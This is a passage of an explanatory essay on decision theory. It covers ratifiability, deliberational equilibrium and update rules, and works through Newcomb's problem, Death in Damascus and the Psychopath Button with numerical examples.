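They then consider stronger standards. One is to use whatever method approaches the best possible performance in the long run. This assumes that the agent can try again after every failure and observe how well it did, whereas an AI catastrophe might allow no second attempt. Another is to rely on methods that have worked before. But past success is a guide to the future only if similar mechanisms are at work, and an agent can't justify its belief about those mechanisms by past success alone without circular reasoning. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we need principles that don't rest on performance. Their examples include Occam's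 razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, and the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish.

Several readers disagreed when the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong. One knew of nobody who claimed that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to determine what to do, and thought the authors should have named their opponents. The authors cited the many arguments that use sure losses to justify rationality norms, and said they had often heard people appeal to performance in conversation. The objection doesn't refute their argument, since they can be right about the standard even if few people rely on it alone. Another reader said that "winning" is a loose word that could include fitting the evidence and taking advice. The authors answered that this looseness was part of their complaint.

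A third reader defended talk of winning in Newcomb's problem itself, saying it is meant to draw attention to how an agent's choice can determine which situations arise. An option that looks worse in a table of payoffs can win because choosing it prevents the bad situation. This describes well how FDT agents get rich when the boxes are transparent. But it assumes that we should judge the agent across all the situations it might have been in, an assumption that causalists and evidentialists reject.

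The most constructive reply was that whole plans are easier to compare than single acts. Someone who cannot tell whether donating to a cause does more good than harm might still prefer the plan "look into it, and donate only if the findings are favourable" to the plan "look into it, and donate nothing". Avoiding dominated plans could then offer more guidance than Clifton and DiGiovanni think it does. They answered that investigating also has side effects, so neither plan is clearly better than not investigating.

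The same discussion brought out a complication in the standard itself. One author agreed that an agent with imprecise probabilities could be inconsistent over time, and end up with a dominated sequence of acts, if it works out its acceptable plans afresh at each step and picks one of them. To prevent this, the agent must also rule out plans that were dominated from its earlier point of view, even if they now look acceptable.

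## Ratifiability: choices that remain best once made

Ranking decision theories by their winnings requires a contested choice of problems and weights, so a designer might prefer a test that doesn't count winnings, such as ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if it still has the best expected effects assuming the agent has settled on it. An agent that makes an unratifiable choice will think, as soon as it has chosen, that it should have chosen something else. It seems that both sides could accept a requirement to avoid such choices.

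### Deciding and acting

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. The first edition (1965) had set out the theory now known as EDT. Skyrms (1990) writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Jeffrey had wanted to do without causal concepts, but that examples like Newcomb's problem convinced him that the option with the highest evidential value isn't always the right one. He hoped that requiring choices to be ratifiable would exclude the wrong ones while leaving the rest of his system intact.

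Jeffrey separated the decision from the act that follows it. Someone who has decided to take one box hasn't yet taken it, and can still consider how she would do if she took both. He advised doing what would be best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen", as Halpern (2018) quotes him in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*. That person knows what she has decided and has inferred from it what the predictor probably did.

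Jeffrey gave only an informal definition. In the formal version that Skyrms uses, K ranges over states of the world that the agent can't influence, such as a full or an empty box. For an agent that has settled on act a, the expected value of act b is

U(b | a) = Σ P(K | a) × V(b, K)

where V(b, K) is the value of doing b in state K. Act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) is at least as high as U(b | a) for every available act b. The table applies this to Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor.

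| The agent has settled on | Chance of a full box | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Only two-boxing passes the test of ratifiability. The $990,000 in the top row is also the value that EDT gives to one-boxing. But EDT compares it with $11,000, the value of two-boxing for someone who has settled on two-boxing, whereas the test compares it with $991,000, the value of two-boxing for someone who has settled on one-boxing.

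Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, extend the definition to policies. They study settings where rewards depend on both the act taken and the agent's probabilities of taking each act. The policy corresponds to Jeffrey's decision, and the agent samples its act from the policy. A policy is ratifiable if, given that policy, every act it might take has the highest expected value of all the available acts. They also define a weaker condition, which requires only that all the acts the policy might take have the same expected value. Any policy that always takes the same act, such as always one-boxing, meets the weaker condition.

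Suppose the predictor reads the agent's probability p of taking one box and puts $1,000,000 in the closed box with the same probability. Then one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. Any policy that ever takes one box therefore fails the stronger test. The only ratifiable policy is always taking both boxes, which earns $1,000, while always taking one box earns $1,000,000.

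### Death in Damascus

No act is ratifiable in Gibbard and Harper's problem Death in Damascus, where a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. If he decides to stay, Death has probably predicted this and is waiting there, so fleeing looks better. If he decides to flee, staying looks better for the same reason.

The man may do better with a mixed choice, in which he sets the probability of each act and lets chance pick one. In the version by Bell and colleagues, survival is worth 10 and death is worth 0. Death knows the man's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, and goes to each city with the same probability as the man does. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability x, then going to Damascus is worth 10x and going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − x). These are equal when x is one half, so the even mixture is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy,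 with an average of 5, whereas always going to the same city yields 0.

Now suppose that meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad. Damascus pays 0 if Death predicted it and 10 if not, while Aleppo pays 5 if Death predicted it and 10 if not. Given a probability x of going to Aleppo,

value of Damascus = 10x

value of Aleppo = 5x + 10(1 − x) = 10 − 5x

These are equal when 15x = 10, so x = 2/3. At any lower x, Aleppo is worth more, so a policy that sometimes goes to Damascus isn't ratifiable. At any higher x, Damascus is worth more, so a policy that sometimes goes to Aleppo isn't ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The average payoff of a policy is

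(1 − x) × 10x + x × (10 − 5x) = 20x − 15x²

This is also highest at x = 2/3, where it is 6.67. Always going to Aleppo would pay only 5.

The ratifiable policy is the best one here only because escaping Death is worth 10 in either city. Schwarz's blog post *Back to ratificationism?* describes a game in which the corresponding prizes differ greatly. An agent may open a black box or a white box. If the predictor expected black, she put $1,000,000 in the white box and $2 in the black one. If she expected white, she put $1,000 in the black box and $1 in the white one. Neither choice is ratifiable, since an agent who settles on either box will expect more money in the other.

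Suppose this predictor, like Death, knows only the agent's probabilities and fills the boxes accordingly. An agent that tosses a fair coin averages about $250,000. But this policy isn't ratifiable, because under it the white box is worth about $500,000 and the black one $501. The two boxes are worth the same only if the million is almost never there, which requires the agent to open the white box about 999 times in 1,000. That is the only ratifiable policy, and it earns about $999.

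### Several ratifiable policies

Some problems have more than one ratifiable policy. In a coordination game that Bell and colleagues discuss, an agent plays against an opponent that draws its act from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. Three policies are ratifiable:

- Always choosing a, which earns 2.
- Always choosing b, which earns 1.
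- Choosing a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3, which earns 0.67.

Always choosing b is ratifiable because an agent that has settled on b expects its opponent to choose b too, and would get nothing by switching to a. In the mixture, a and b are both worth 2/3 (2 × 1/3 and 1 × 2/3), so neither looks better. Each of these policies is a Nash equilibrium when both players follow it, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

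Skyrms describes a similar game with a "nice demon", who rewards the agent for being predictable. The agent receives 1 for one act and 2 for another, but only if the demon predicted its choice. Both acts are ratifiable. An agent that begins 90% confident that the demon predicted the lower-reward act will value that act at 0.9 and the higher-reward act at 0.2, so CDT recommends the lower-reward act. An EDT agent takes the higher-reward act, because whichever act it chose, it would be convinced that the demon had predicted that act. A rule to choose the ratifiable act with the highest reward would also recommend the higher-reward act, but that rule uses a success criterion.

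### The Psychopath Button

In 2007 Andy Egan published a case that many think counts against CDT. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them, but would far rather live among them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, though pressing it doesn't turn anyone into one.

Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, assigns pressing a value of 10 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −90 if he is, and doing nothing a value of 0. If Paul starts out 95% confident that he isn't one, the value of pressing by the CDT formula is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so he should press. But once he has decided to press, he should be almost certain that he is a psychopath, and the value of pressing falls to nearly −90.

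Egan thought pressing the button was irrational. *Egan and Agents* reports that in informal polls, trained philosophers with no background in decision theory strongly agreed with him. Causalists can't defend pressing the way they defend two-boxing, because a psychopath who presses would have lived if he had done nothing. EDT gives the popular answer here but seems to go wrong in cases like the smoking lesion, so Egan thought neither EDT nor causal decision theory was right.

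Adding a ratifiability requirement to CDT doesn't solve the problem. If Paul settles on doing nothing, he can again be confident that he isn't a psychopath, and then pressing the button looks better. So neither option is ratifiable.

Some writers doubt that the case is a counterexample. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* objects instead that Egan and CDT evaluate inconsistent descriptions of the situation. However, it accepts that CDT can recommend unratifiable acts, and considers this a problem because deciding means forming an intention, and an intention to perform such an act would look mistaken as soon as the agent formed it.

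Schwarz denies that CDT recommends pressing. If pressing were rational and Paul knew he was rational, he would know he was going to press, so he couldn't be confident that he wasn't a psychopath. Schwarz thinks CDT instead recommends a state of indecision, in which Paul is 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press. Paul then assigns a 10% probability to being a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as doing nothing.

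Ahmed argues against this kind of response in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. He adds a second button, which does the same thing as the first for a small fee, but pressing it is no evidence of psychopathy. CDT ranks the second button above doing nothing. It also ranks the first button above the second, because they have the same effects and the first is free. So, Ahmed argues, CDT must rank the first button above doing nothing. Schwarz replies that the value of pressing the first button depends on what else is available. If Paul must press one of the buttons, CDT recommends the free one. He should then expect to press it, conclude that he is a psychopath, and value pressing it at −90. When he can do nothing instead, he should be undecided, and pressing it is worth 0.

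This seems a good reply to Ahmed, but indecision may still lead to losses. As *Cheating Death in Damascus* notes, a causalist who is undecided in this way might press the button with some small probability. If nearly everyone who presses really is a psychopath, someone who presses one time in ten loses about 9 on average, while someone who never presses loses nothing. The value of 0 is correct only if the final step from indecision to action gives no further evidence of psychopathy. An FDT agent never presses, at least if being a psychopath is a matter of how one's decision procedure would respond in such situations.

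### Ahmed's coin

In Ahmed's variant of Death in Damascus, Death can predict whether the man will pay $1 to let a coin choose his city, but not how the coin will land. *Cheating Death in Damascus* values the man's life at $1,000. Let x now be his probability that Death is in Aleppo. Staying in Damascus is then worth 1,000x, going to Aleppo 1,000(1 − x), and buying the toss 499. The values of the two cities add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more. CDT therefore never recommends buying the toss, wherever the man thinks Death is. If Death predicts everything except the coin, half of those who buy the toss survive and everyone else dies.

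Buying the toss has the best prospects in advance, but it is not ratifiable. Someone who has decided to buy it can see that going straight to one of the cities would give him at least as good a chance of survival and save him the dollar.

Schwarz, in a 2017 post, *Dicing with death*, replies that much depends on what Death can predict about a man who can't decide. If the man is still undecided when he stops deliberating, something other than reasoning has to determine where he goes, and Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee this too. The table gives the average results for all four possibilities, with a life again worth $1,000 and assuming for now that CDT recommends being evenly undecided between the cities.

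| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 500 | 499 |
| The coin only | 500 | 0 |
| How indecision ends, but not the coin | 0 | 499 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better only in the third row, which is Ahmed's case. Schwarz argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there either. An undecided man knows that Death will find him, so going to either city, or buying the toss, looks better than remaining undecided. CDT then endorses nothing he could do, which Schwarz admits is awkward but finds intuitive. Suppose the man had to give up his arms to get the toss. EDT might still recommend doing so. But if he were confident that he would give them up, he should realise that going straight to Aleppo would give him a fair chance of surviving with his arms.

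Lu objects in *On Dicing with Death* that Ahmed's story needs an explanation of how Death can predict nearly everything but not the coin. Lu argues that with such an explanation, it is no longer clear that the man should buy the toss. *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes the opposite view and doubts that even committed causalists would refuse the coin if they were really in this situation.

### Whether an agent can randomise

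If a problem has no ratifiable act, causalists often appeal to mixed choices. Halpern proves that a ratifiable choice always exists if randomising carries no penalty and provides no evidence beyond what the acts in the mixture provide. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities.

Halpern also shows how each of his conditions can fail. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, she doesn't expect the agent to choose. If randomising is free and uninformative, an even mixture is ratifiable. But if she puts the money in the red box whenever she expects the agent to randomise, an agent that has settled on a mixture will prefer to take the red box outright. A fee for randomising causes a similar problem in rock-paper-scissors. Any player who randomises could save the fee by choosing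 a single best response to the other player, but no pair of fixed choices is stable.

People may not be able to randomise at all. Meacham points out that they usually lack a suitable device, and thinks that giving them one changes the case, because the man's prospects are then much better than in the original story. Meacham accepts that such a device would be useful, but so would omniscience, and nobody excuses a theory's bad advice to ordinary people just because it would give an omniscient agent good advice.

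Choosing at random in one's head may not help. In one version of the problem in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, fleeing costs $1, and a causalist's reasoning leads him to stay with probability 0.5005 and flee with probability 0.4995. He can't foresee which he will do, but Death can, so he always dies, and nearly half the time he also pays the dollar.

Mixed choices are more realistic for machines. Bell and colleagues note that AI systems can at least act pseudo-randomly, using numbers that look random but come from a fixed calculation. A predictor that has both the source code and the calculation's starting number can predict the act itself, so the mixture offers no protection against it.

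Randomising also raises a question about responsibility. Ahmed asks how Paul could be 90% confident that he will do nothing if he finds both options equally attractive, and whether he would have given up his agency. Schwarz answers that someone choosing between two equally good things can resolve to take one and then be confident of taking it. He also suggests that an undecided agent has "reduced agency", because it fully controls its state of indecision but has only probabilistic control over what its body does. If he is right, one could blame Paul for leaving himself a 10% chance of pressing, but not for what happened after that.

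### Requirement, tie-breaker or irrelevance

The main argument for requiring ratifiability is that a choice shouldn't depend on beliefs that the agent will give up as soon as it chooses. Paul's initial case for pressing relies on his confidence that he isn't a psychopath, and he can't keep that confidence once he has decided to press. Skyrms gives a more formal argument. He proves that if an agent is certain that it will take in some information and then do whatever CDT recommends, and knows how it will break any ties, it must already be certain that it will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent must be certain from the start that it will take both boxes.

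That argument works only if there is a ratifiable act. In problems like Death in Damascus there isn't one, unless the agent can randomise, so no agent can meet Skyrms's assumptions. Harper seems to consider ratifiability a general requirement, and says that cases in which nothing is ratifiable are "genuinely pathological". He is content for CDT to recommend nothing in them. Halpern doesn't find it pathological to penalise randomising, since it takes mental effort. He agrees with Joyce that the agent should do what CDT recommends, even if it regrets the choice afterwards. Skyrms thinks an agent that foresees that no option will be ratifiable may as well ignore ratifiability and take the option that currently looks best.

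Gibbard and Harper had already argued that unstable choices are no objection to CDT. They thought that "the strangeness lies in the cases", because any reason the man has to think he will go to Aleppo is a reason to stay in Damascus. Meacham is less satisfied, and discusses a version by the philosopher Reed Richter in which the instability leaves the man worse off. The man is in the desert halfway between the cities, and jackals will eat him if he is still there at nightfall. Each step towards one city makes him more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. A follower of CDT can foresee that he will spend hours walking back and forth, tired and thirsty, before he hurries to the nearer city.

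Ratifiability could also have a smaller role, as one consideration among several or as a tie-breaker between otherwise equally good options. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz argued in 1985 that the stability of a choice should carry at least some weight, but by 1988 he held that it gives an agent no reason for or against any option. The coordination game makes this later view plausible. Always choosing b is perfectly stable, but that is no reason to prefer it to a policy that earns twice as much.

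### Ratifiability without success

In an example by Bell and colleagues, the only ratifiable policy earns far less than the best policy. One of two acts always pays exactly 1 more than the other, but both payoffs fall steeply as the agent's probabilities of choosing each act move away from an even split. The only ratifiable policy is always to take the better-paying act, and it earns −24. The best policy takes that act 50.5% of the time and earns about 0.5. It fails even the weaker version of the ratifiability test, because it sometimes takes each act and the two acts have different values.

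*Cheating Death in Damascus* has a case in which the best choice is a single act. The man can also climb Mount Olympus, and Death is never wrong about where he will go. If he goes to Aleppo or Damascus, he dies and gets 0. If he climbs, he also dies, but he speaks with the gods first, so climbing is worth 500 overall. Climbing isn't ratifiable, because if Death is waiting on Olympus, the man would get 1,000 by going to either city. Wherever Death is, at least one of the cities would be better than climbing, but everyone who climbs gets 500 and everyone else gets 0.

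A causalist can accept these results, but she can't offer ratifiability to evidentialists as a neutral test. As Skyrms points out, the formal definition relies on a list of states that the agent can't influence, and drawing up that list requires causal judgement. Jeffrey also couldn't have used EDT's own formula for the comparison. Once an agent is certain that it will take one box, taking both has probability zero, so its value is undefined in EDT.

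Jeffrey's separation of the decision from the act may not avoid this. An agent could decide to take one box and then take both by mistake, but Skyrms notes that the act may still be evidence about the world after the decision has been made. Jeffrey reported an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its clone. If the clone tends to make the same slips, defecting by mistake is evidence that the clone has defected too. An evidentialist could then stand by a decision to cooperate, whereas on the causal definition only defection is ratifiable.

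## Deliberation as a process that may not settle

The test for whether a choice is ratifiable starts with an agent that has already settled on it. The test doesn't explain how an agent settles on anything when its own reasoning keeps changing its beliefs. In Death in Damascus, a man who starts to lean towards Aleppo has evidence that Death predicted Aleppo. Damascus then looks better, so he leans towards Damascus, which is evidence that Death predicted Damascus.

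Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, explains how leaning toward an act changes the expected values. As the man becomes more confident that he will perform an act, he adjusts his other beliefs in proportion, but doesn't change his view of how likely each prediction is given each act. If he thinks Death never errs, his probability that Death is in Aleppo always equals his probability of going there himself.

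The same feedback occurs in Newcomb's problem, but it never changes a causalist's mind, because taking both boxes still looks $1,000 better no matter how unlikely she comes to think it is that the million is there.

### Skyrms's rule

Skyrms's book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990) treats deliberation as a calculation that the agent repeats. The agent doesn't jump straight to the act that looks best. It becomes somewhat more confident of acts that look better than average, updates its other beliefs, and works out the expected values again. One of Skyrms's rules for the size of each step is

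P′(a) = (k × P(a) + G(a)) ÷ (k + Σ G(b))

- P(a) is the agent's present probability of doing a, and P′(a) is its probability after the step.
- U(a) is the expected value of a by CDT's formula, given the agent's present beliefs.
- M is the current average, Σ P(b) × U(b), which is what the agent expects to get as things stand.
- G(a) is the advantage of a over the average, U(a) − M, or zero if a is no better than average.
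- k is a positive number that controls the pace. The larger it is, the less the probabilities move in one step.

The sums run over all the available acts, and the division keeps the probabilities adding up to one.

In the version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death is less bad in Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5x and Damascus 10x, where x is the man's probability of going to Aleppo. If he starts at x = 0.5, Aleppo is worth 7.5, Damascus 5 and the average is 6.25, so Aleppo's advantage over the average is 1.25. With k = 10, his new probability of going to Aleppo is (10 × 0.5 + 1.25) ÷ (10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.556.

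| Steps taken | Probability of Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Aleppo's advantage over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 7.50 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 7.22 | 5.56 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 58.6% | 7.07 | 5.86 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 60.6% | 6.97 | 6.06 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 6.85 | 6.30 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 65.4% | 6.73 | 6.54 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 66.5% | 6.68 | 6.65 | 0.01 |

The steps get smaller as the probability approaches 2/3. At that point both cities are worth 6.67, so the rule leaves the probability unchanged. This is a deliberational equilibrium, a state of belief about one's own choice that further deliberation would not change. The man has stopped deliberating but is still uncertain where he will go.

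He reaches this state only if he moves slowly enough. With k = 1, the first step takes him from 50% to 78%, well past the equilibrium. Damascus now looks better, and the next steps take him to 34%, 84% and 26%. He ends up swinging between about 24% and 87% forever. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that such swings can occur only when deliberation moves in separate steps. If the man changed his mind continuously, he would certainly reach equilibrium in this problem, and he can also get there in steps if his adjustments shrink suitably over time.

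### Two places to stop

In other problems, leaning towards an act makes it look better. Fusco imagines a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. Yesterday an excellent predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the resident to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected the resident to go. If s is the resident's probability of going, staying is worth 10(1 − s) dollars and going is worth 15s. The two are equal when s is 40%. Each step of deliberation makes staying look better if s is below 40%, and going look better if s is above it.

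| Steps taken (k = 10) | Probability of Secaucus, starting at 25% | Probability of Secaucus, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.9% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 20.8% | 62.1% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 79.0% |
| 10 | 10.3% | 90.3% |
| In the long run | 0% | 100% |
| Winnings | $10 | $15 |

The two residents face the same predictor, want the same thing and follow the same rule, but one of them earns $5 less because of what she initially believed about herself. That belief can be reasonable, since in Fusco's story the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken every month for years and the resident has always collected it there. A resident who started at exactly 40% would stay there, but the slightest change in her beliefs would send her towards one of the towns.

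Fusco then adds a second predictor, who put $20 in the resident's bank account if he expected her to stay in Hoboken. Another $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless of the predictions. On its own, this second setup is a small version of Newcomb's problem, in which going to Secaucus is always $5 better. When the resident faces both predictors at once, she gets $30 if she stays as predicted and $20 if she goes as predicted. The tipping point falls to 20%, so a resident who starts at 25% now goes to Secaucus. She ends up with $20, although the better end point paid $30. With only the first predictor, she also reached the worse end point, getting $10 instead of $15.

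### Arntzenius and regret

Arntzenius, in *No Regrets* (2008), uses Skyrms's process to repair CDT. He starts from a maxim named after Edith Piaf, who sang "Non, je ne regrette rien": if someone is rational, she shouldn't be able to tell in advance that she will wish she had decided differently. CDT violates this maxim in the Psychopath Button, which he retells with a man called Johnny. Pushing the button is worth −100 to Johnny if he is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, and refraining is worth 0. Johnny thinks there is a 90% chance that he is a psychopath if he pushes, and no chance if he doesn't.

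Like Paul in Egan's original, Johnny will regret either decision. Pushing is worth 8.9 while he is 99% sure he isn't a psychopath, but −89 once he has decided to push.

Arntzenius proposes that Johnny change his mind gradually until he reaches equilibrium. Pushing and refraining are both worth 0 when Johnny's probability of being a psychopath is 1/11. By Johnny's own estimates, that happens when his probability of pushing is 10/99, or about 10%. (Arntzenius gives slightly lower figures, at which pushing would still be worth 1.) At equilibrium, Johnny has no reason to revise his beliefs and nothing to regret.

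But it isn't obvious what Johnny has decided. Arntzenius tentatively treats a mixed decision as just the probabilities an agent assigns to its acts when it finishes deliberating. He rejects the more natural idea that Johnny hands the choice to a chance device, for the same reasons Meacham does. On Arntzenius's view, decision theory is a standard for an agent's beliefs about what it will do, and no longer for its acts. He admits that this is odd and that he isn't fully convinced. If Johnny ends up pushing, the theory gives no grounds for calling his act irrational, provided he gave pushing the right probability beforehand.

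Arntzenius shows that an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many acts and states of the world and the update rule is continuous, so that small changes in the agent's beliefs produce small changes in the result. His proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a suitable space to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The proof doesn't cover a predictor that rewards only agents whose final probabilities are all strictly between 0 and 1, because the reward would disappear abruptly at certainty. Arntzenius thinks no physical system could work this way if the laws of nature are continuous. Schwarz also recommends a stable state of indecision when no act is ratifiable, but he thinks some problems have neither a ratifiable act nor such a state, and he isn't sure what to say about them.

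Fusco's first game has more than one equilibrium, and where an agent ends up can depend on its initial beliefs and the details of its update rule. Arntzenius considers this unfortunate for an ideally rational person, so he treats the step-by-step process only as an aid to seeing that equilibria exist. He requires a rational person to be in an equilibrium whose expected value is at least as high as that of any other. Under this requirement, the resident goes to Secaucus when there is one predictor and stays in Hoboken when there are two.

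The extra requirement is hard to justify on causal grounds. A resident who starts at 25% thinks the money is probably in Hoboken and knows that she can't move it. The Secaucus equilibrium is better only because someone in it would have different beliefs about where the money already is. Causalists reject this kind of reason for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so they need to explain why they accept it here.

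Evidentialists can deliberate in the same way, and Arntzenius defines a version of his theory for them. If the resident doesn't change her beliefs about what each act would indicate, EDT values Hoboken at $10 and Secaucus at $15 however she is leaning, so she ends up in Secaucus from any starting point. But noticing her own leaning might change what her act would indicate. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends a theory by the philosopher Simon Huttegger in which deliberation brings evidentialists and causalists to the same recommendations. If they all end up taking both boxes, as Jeffrey once hoped ratifiability would ensure, evidentialists lose the riches that their supporters cite in their favour.

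### Joyce on full information

Joyce reaches a similar conclusion to Arntzenius from a principle about evidence. According to Armendt, Joyce holds that an agent must take in any free information that bears on its decision before it decides. An agent's leanings are free information about what someone has predicted, and they keep providing more until the agent reaches equilibrium. Its beliefs are good enough to act on only at that point. Joyce adds that CDT's real recommendation all along is the one it makes at equilibrium.

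At equilibrium, every act still under consideration has the same expected value, so the agent may choose any of them. In the Psychopath Button, both pushing and refraining are therefore permissible. Johnny initially feels sure that he isn't a psychopath, but Joyce denies that CDT therefore tells him to push, because that feeling won't survive further thought. Joyce suggests that people find pushing irrational partly because of how Egan framed the case and because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

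On Joyce's theory, CDT doesn't require Johnny to push, but it still permits him to, even though someone who pushes should be 90% sure that he is about to die. Many people think Johnny is required not to push. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) offers causalists another way to favour caution. He argues that in unstable problems with a safe option, CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is neutral about risk. A causalist can adopt a risk-averse version of CDT, or reject the intuition in favour of safety by arguing that risk aversion is irrational.

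In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) tentatively prefers Joyce's approach to Arntzenius's. He argues that Arntzenius's approach depends, in many cases, on an incorrect way of calculating expected value. The method of calculation matters a great deal in Johnny's case. If we use the value of pushing at equilibrium, which is 0, his indecision seems to lose him nothing. But if 90% of those who push really are psychopaths, he faces the same average loss as Paul, about 9.

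### Stopping early

Armendt thinks CDT needs neither Joyce's addition nor Arntzenius's. At every moment of deliberation, it recommends the act with the highest expected value given the agent's beliefs at that moment, and that act is rational if the agent has to act then. People stop deliberating because they get tired, have other things to do or run out of time, and sometimes they should stop, because thinking takes time and effort.

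He applies this to another of Egan's cases, the Murder Lesion. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing him is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a trained shot and doesn't expect to shoot, so she thinks that if she did, she would hit. But she knows that most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake when they shoot. Egan says that CDT recommends shooting, although Mary can be confident that if she shoots, she will miss.

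Armendt answers that Egan takes a recommendation based on Mary's first beliefs and criticises it using her later ones. CDT recommends shooting while Mary expects to hit, then recommends against it once she has considered what her intention to shoot reveals and expects to miss. Armendt suspects that people who find shooting irrational have stopped deliberating at this point. If Mary continued, she would notice that someone who is about to refrain probably doesn't have the lesion, and shooting would look good again.

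This is a fair defence of CDT as a standard for judging acts, but it makes the recommended act depend on when the agent stops deliberating. In the fast version of Death in Damascus, with k = 1, the man should go to Damascus if he stops after one step and to Aleppo if he stops after two. A machine's designer would therefore determine the recommended act by setting a time limit.

Armendt has a simpler suggestion for agents who recognise this kind of problem. Since they can predict that deliberation would end in a tie, they should skip the rest of it and just pick an option. He thinks Arntzenius and Joyce could accept this too, and that their theories would be hard to use without some such shortcut, because the equilibrium in a lopsided problem is difficult to find.

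Picking raises a new difficulty for an agent that knows how it picks. Suppose a machine breaks every tie by taking the option that comes first in alphabetical order. Once it reaches the equilibrium in Death in Damascus, it will certainly go to Aleppo. If it knows this, it should assign a probability of 100% to going to Aleppo, not 2/3, so it isn't in equilibrium. It can stay in equilibrium only if it doesn't know how it will break the tie, or if it breaks the tie at random with the equilibrium probabilities.

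### Self-reinforcing choices and small changes

Hare and Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* discusses theories that imply Decision Dependence, the claim that in some cases what an agent ought to do in light of its beliefs depends on what it believes it will do. In Fusco's game, such theories lead to the strange advice that a resident should choose Hoboken if she expects to stay there and Secaucus if she expects to leave.

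Their three-crate game is more damaging. The causalist ends up with nothing in crate C because becoming confident that she won't take A removes her reason to think it worth taking.

Lauro and Huttegger (2020) argue in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* that two kinds of instability undermine this objection. The first is the familiar failure to settle on an act. The second is structural instability, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The description of a structurally unstable problem leaves open some basic features of how deliberation will go, and a tiny change in the description can make a large difference.

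In the crates example, whether C is a stable end point depends on where the predictor puts a single dollar, even though a million is at stake. When she expects C, she leaves all three crates empty, so an agent that is certain of taking C has no reason to prefer one crate to another. If she put a dollar in A whenever she expected C, that agent would prefer A and start to move away from C. If she put the dollar in C instead, the agent would have a reason to stay.

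One could reasonably distrust a verdict that depends on an exact tie, but Hare and Hedden could avoid the tie by adopting the version with the extra dollar in C. A causalist who was certain of taking C would then stay with it and collect $1, while people who took A collected $1 million. Structural instability is a good reason to doubt that a causalist must end up taking C, but it doesn't improve the outcome for one who does.

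Results can also depend on the update rule. Another rule that Skyrms considers multiplies each act's probability by the ratio of its expected value to the current average. Both of his rules "seek the good", meaning that they raise an act's probability only if the act looks better than the current average, and raise the total probability of all such acts. Arntzenius and Joyce require only that a rule seek the good, but this requirement doesn't determine the outcome, as a game with three towns shows.

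Suppose that a predictor leaves money only in the town where she expects the agent to go. She leaves $10 if that is the first town, $40 if it is the second and $1 if it is the third. The agent's initial probabilities for the towns are 42%, 10% and 48%, so the expected payoffs are $4.20, $4.00 and $0.48, and the first town looks best by a small margin.

| Steps taken | First rule (k = 10): $10 town | First rule (k = 10): $40 town | Ratio rule: $10 town | Ratio rule: $40 town |
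|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 10% | 42% | 10% |
| 1 | 45% | 19% | 74% | 17% |
| 2 | 36% | 41% | 83% | 17% |
| 3 | 19% | 68% | 86% | 14% |
| In the long run | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The first rule adds a similar amount to the probability of each promising town, which helps the $40 town more because its probability was so low. The ratio rule favours towns that the agent already considered likely. An agent using the first rule finishes with $40 and one using the ratio rule finishes with $10, though both started with the same beliefs and moved towards acts that looked better than average.

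The rules' results also depend on how we write down the payoffs. If we use cents instead of dollars, every advantage in Skyrms's first rule becomes 100 times larger, which has the same effect as dividing k by 100. The ratio rule gives the same results in cents as in dollars, but its results change if we add $100 to every payoff. Decision theorists usually regard both the unit and the zero point of a scale of value as arbitrary, so neither should affect what a rational agent does.

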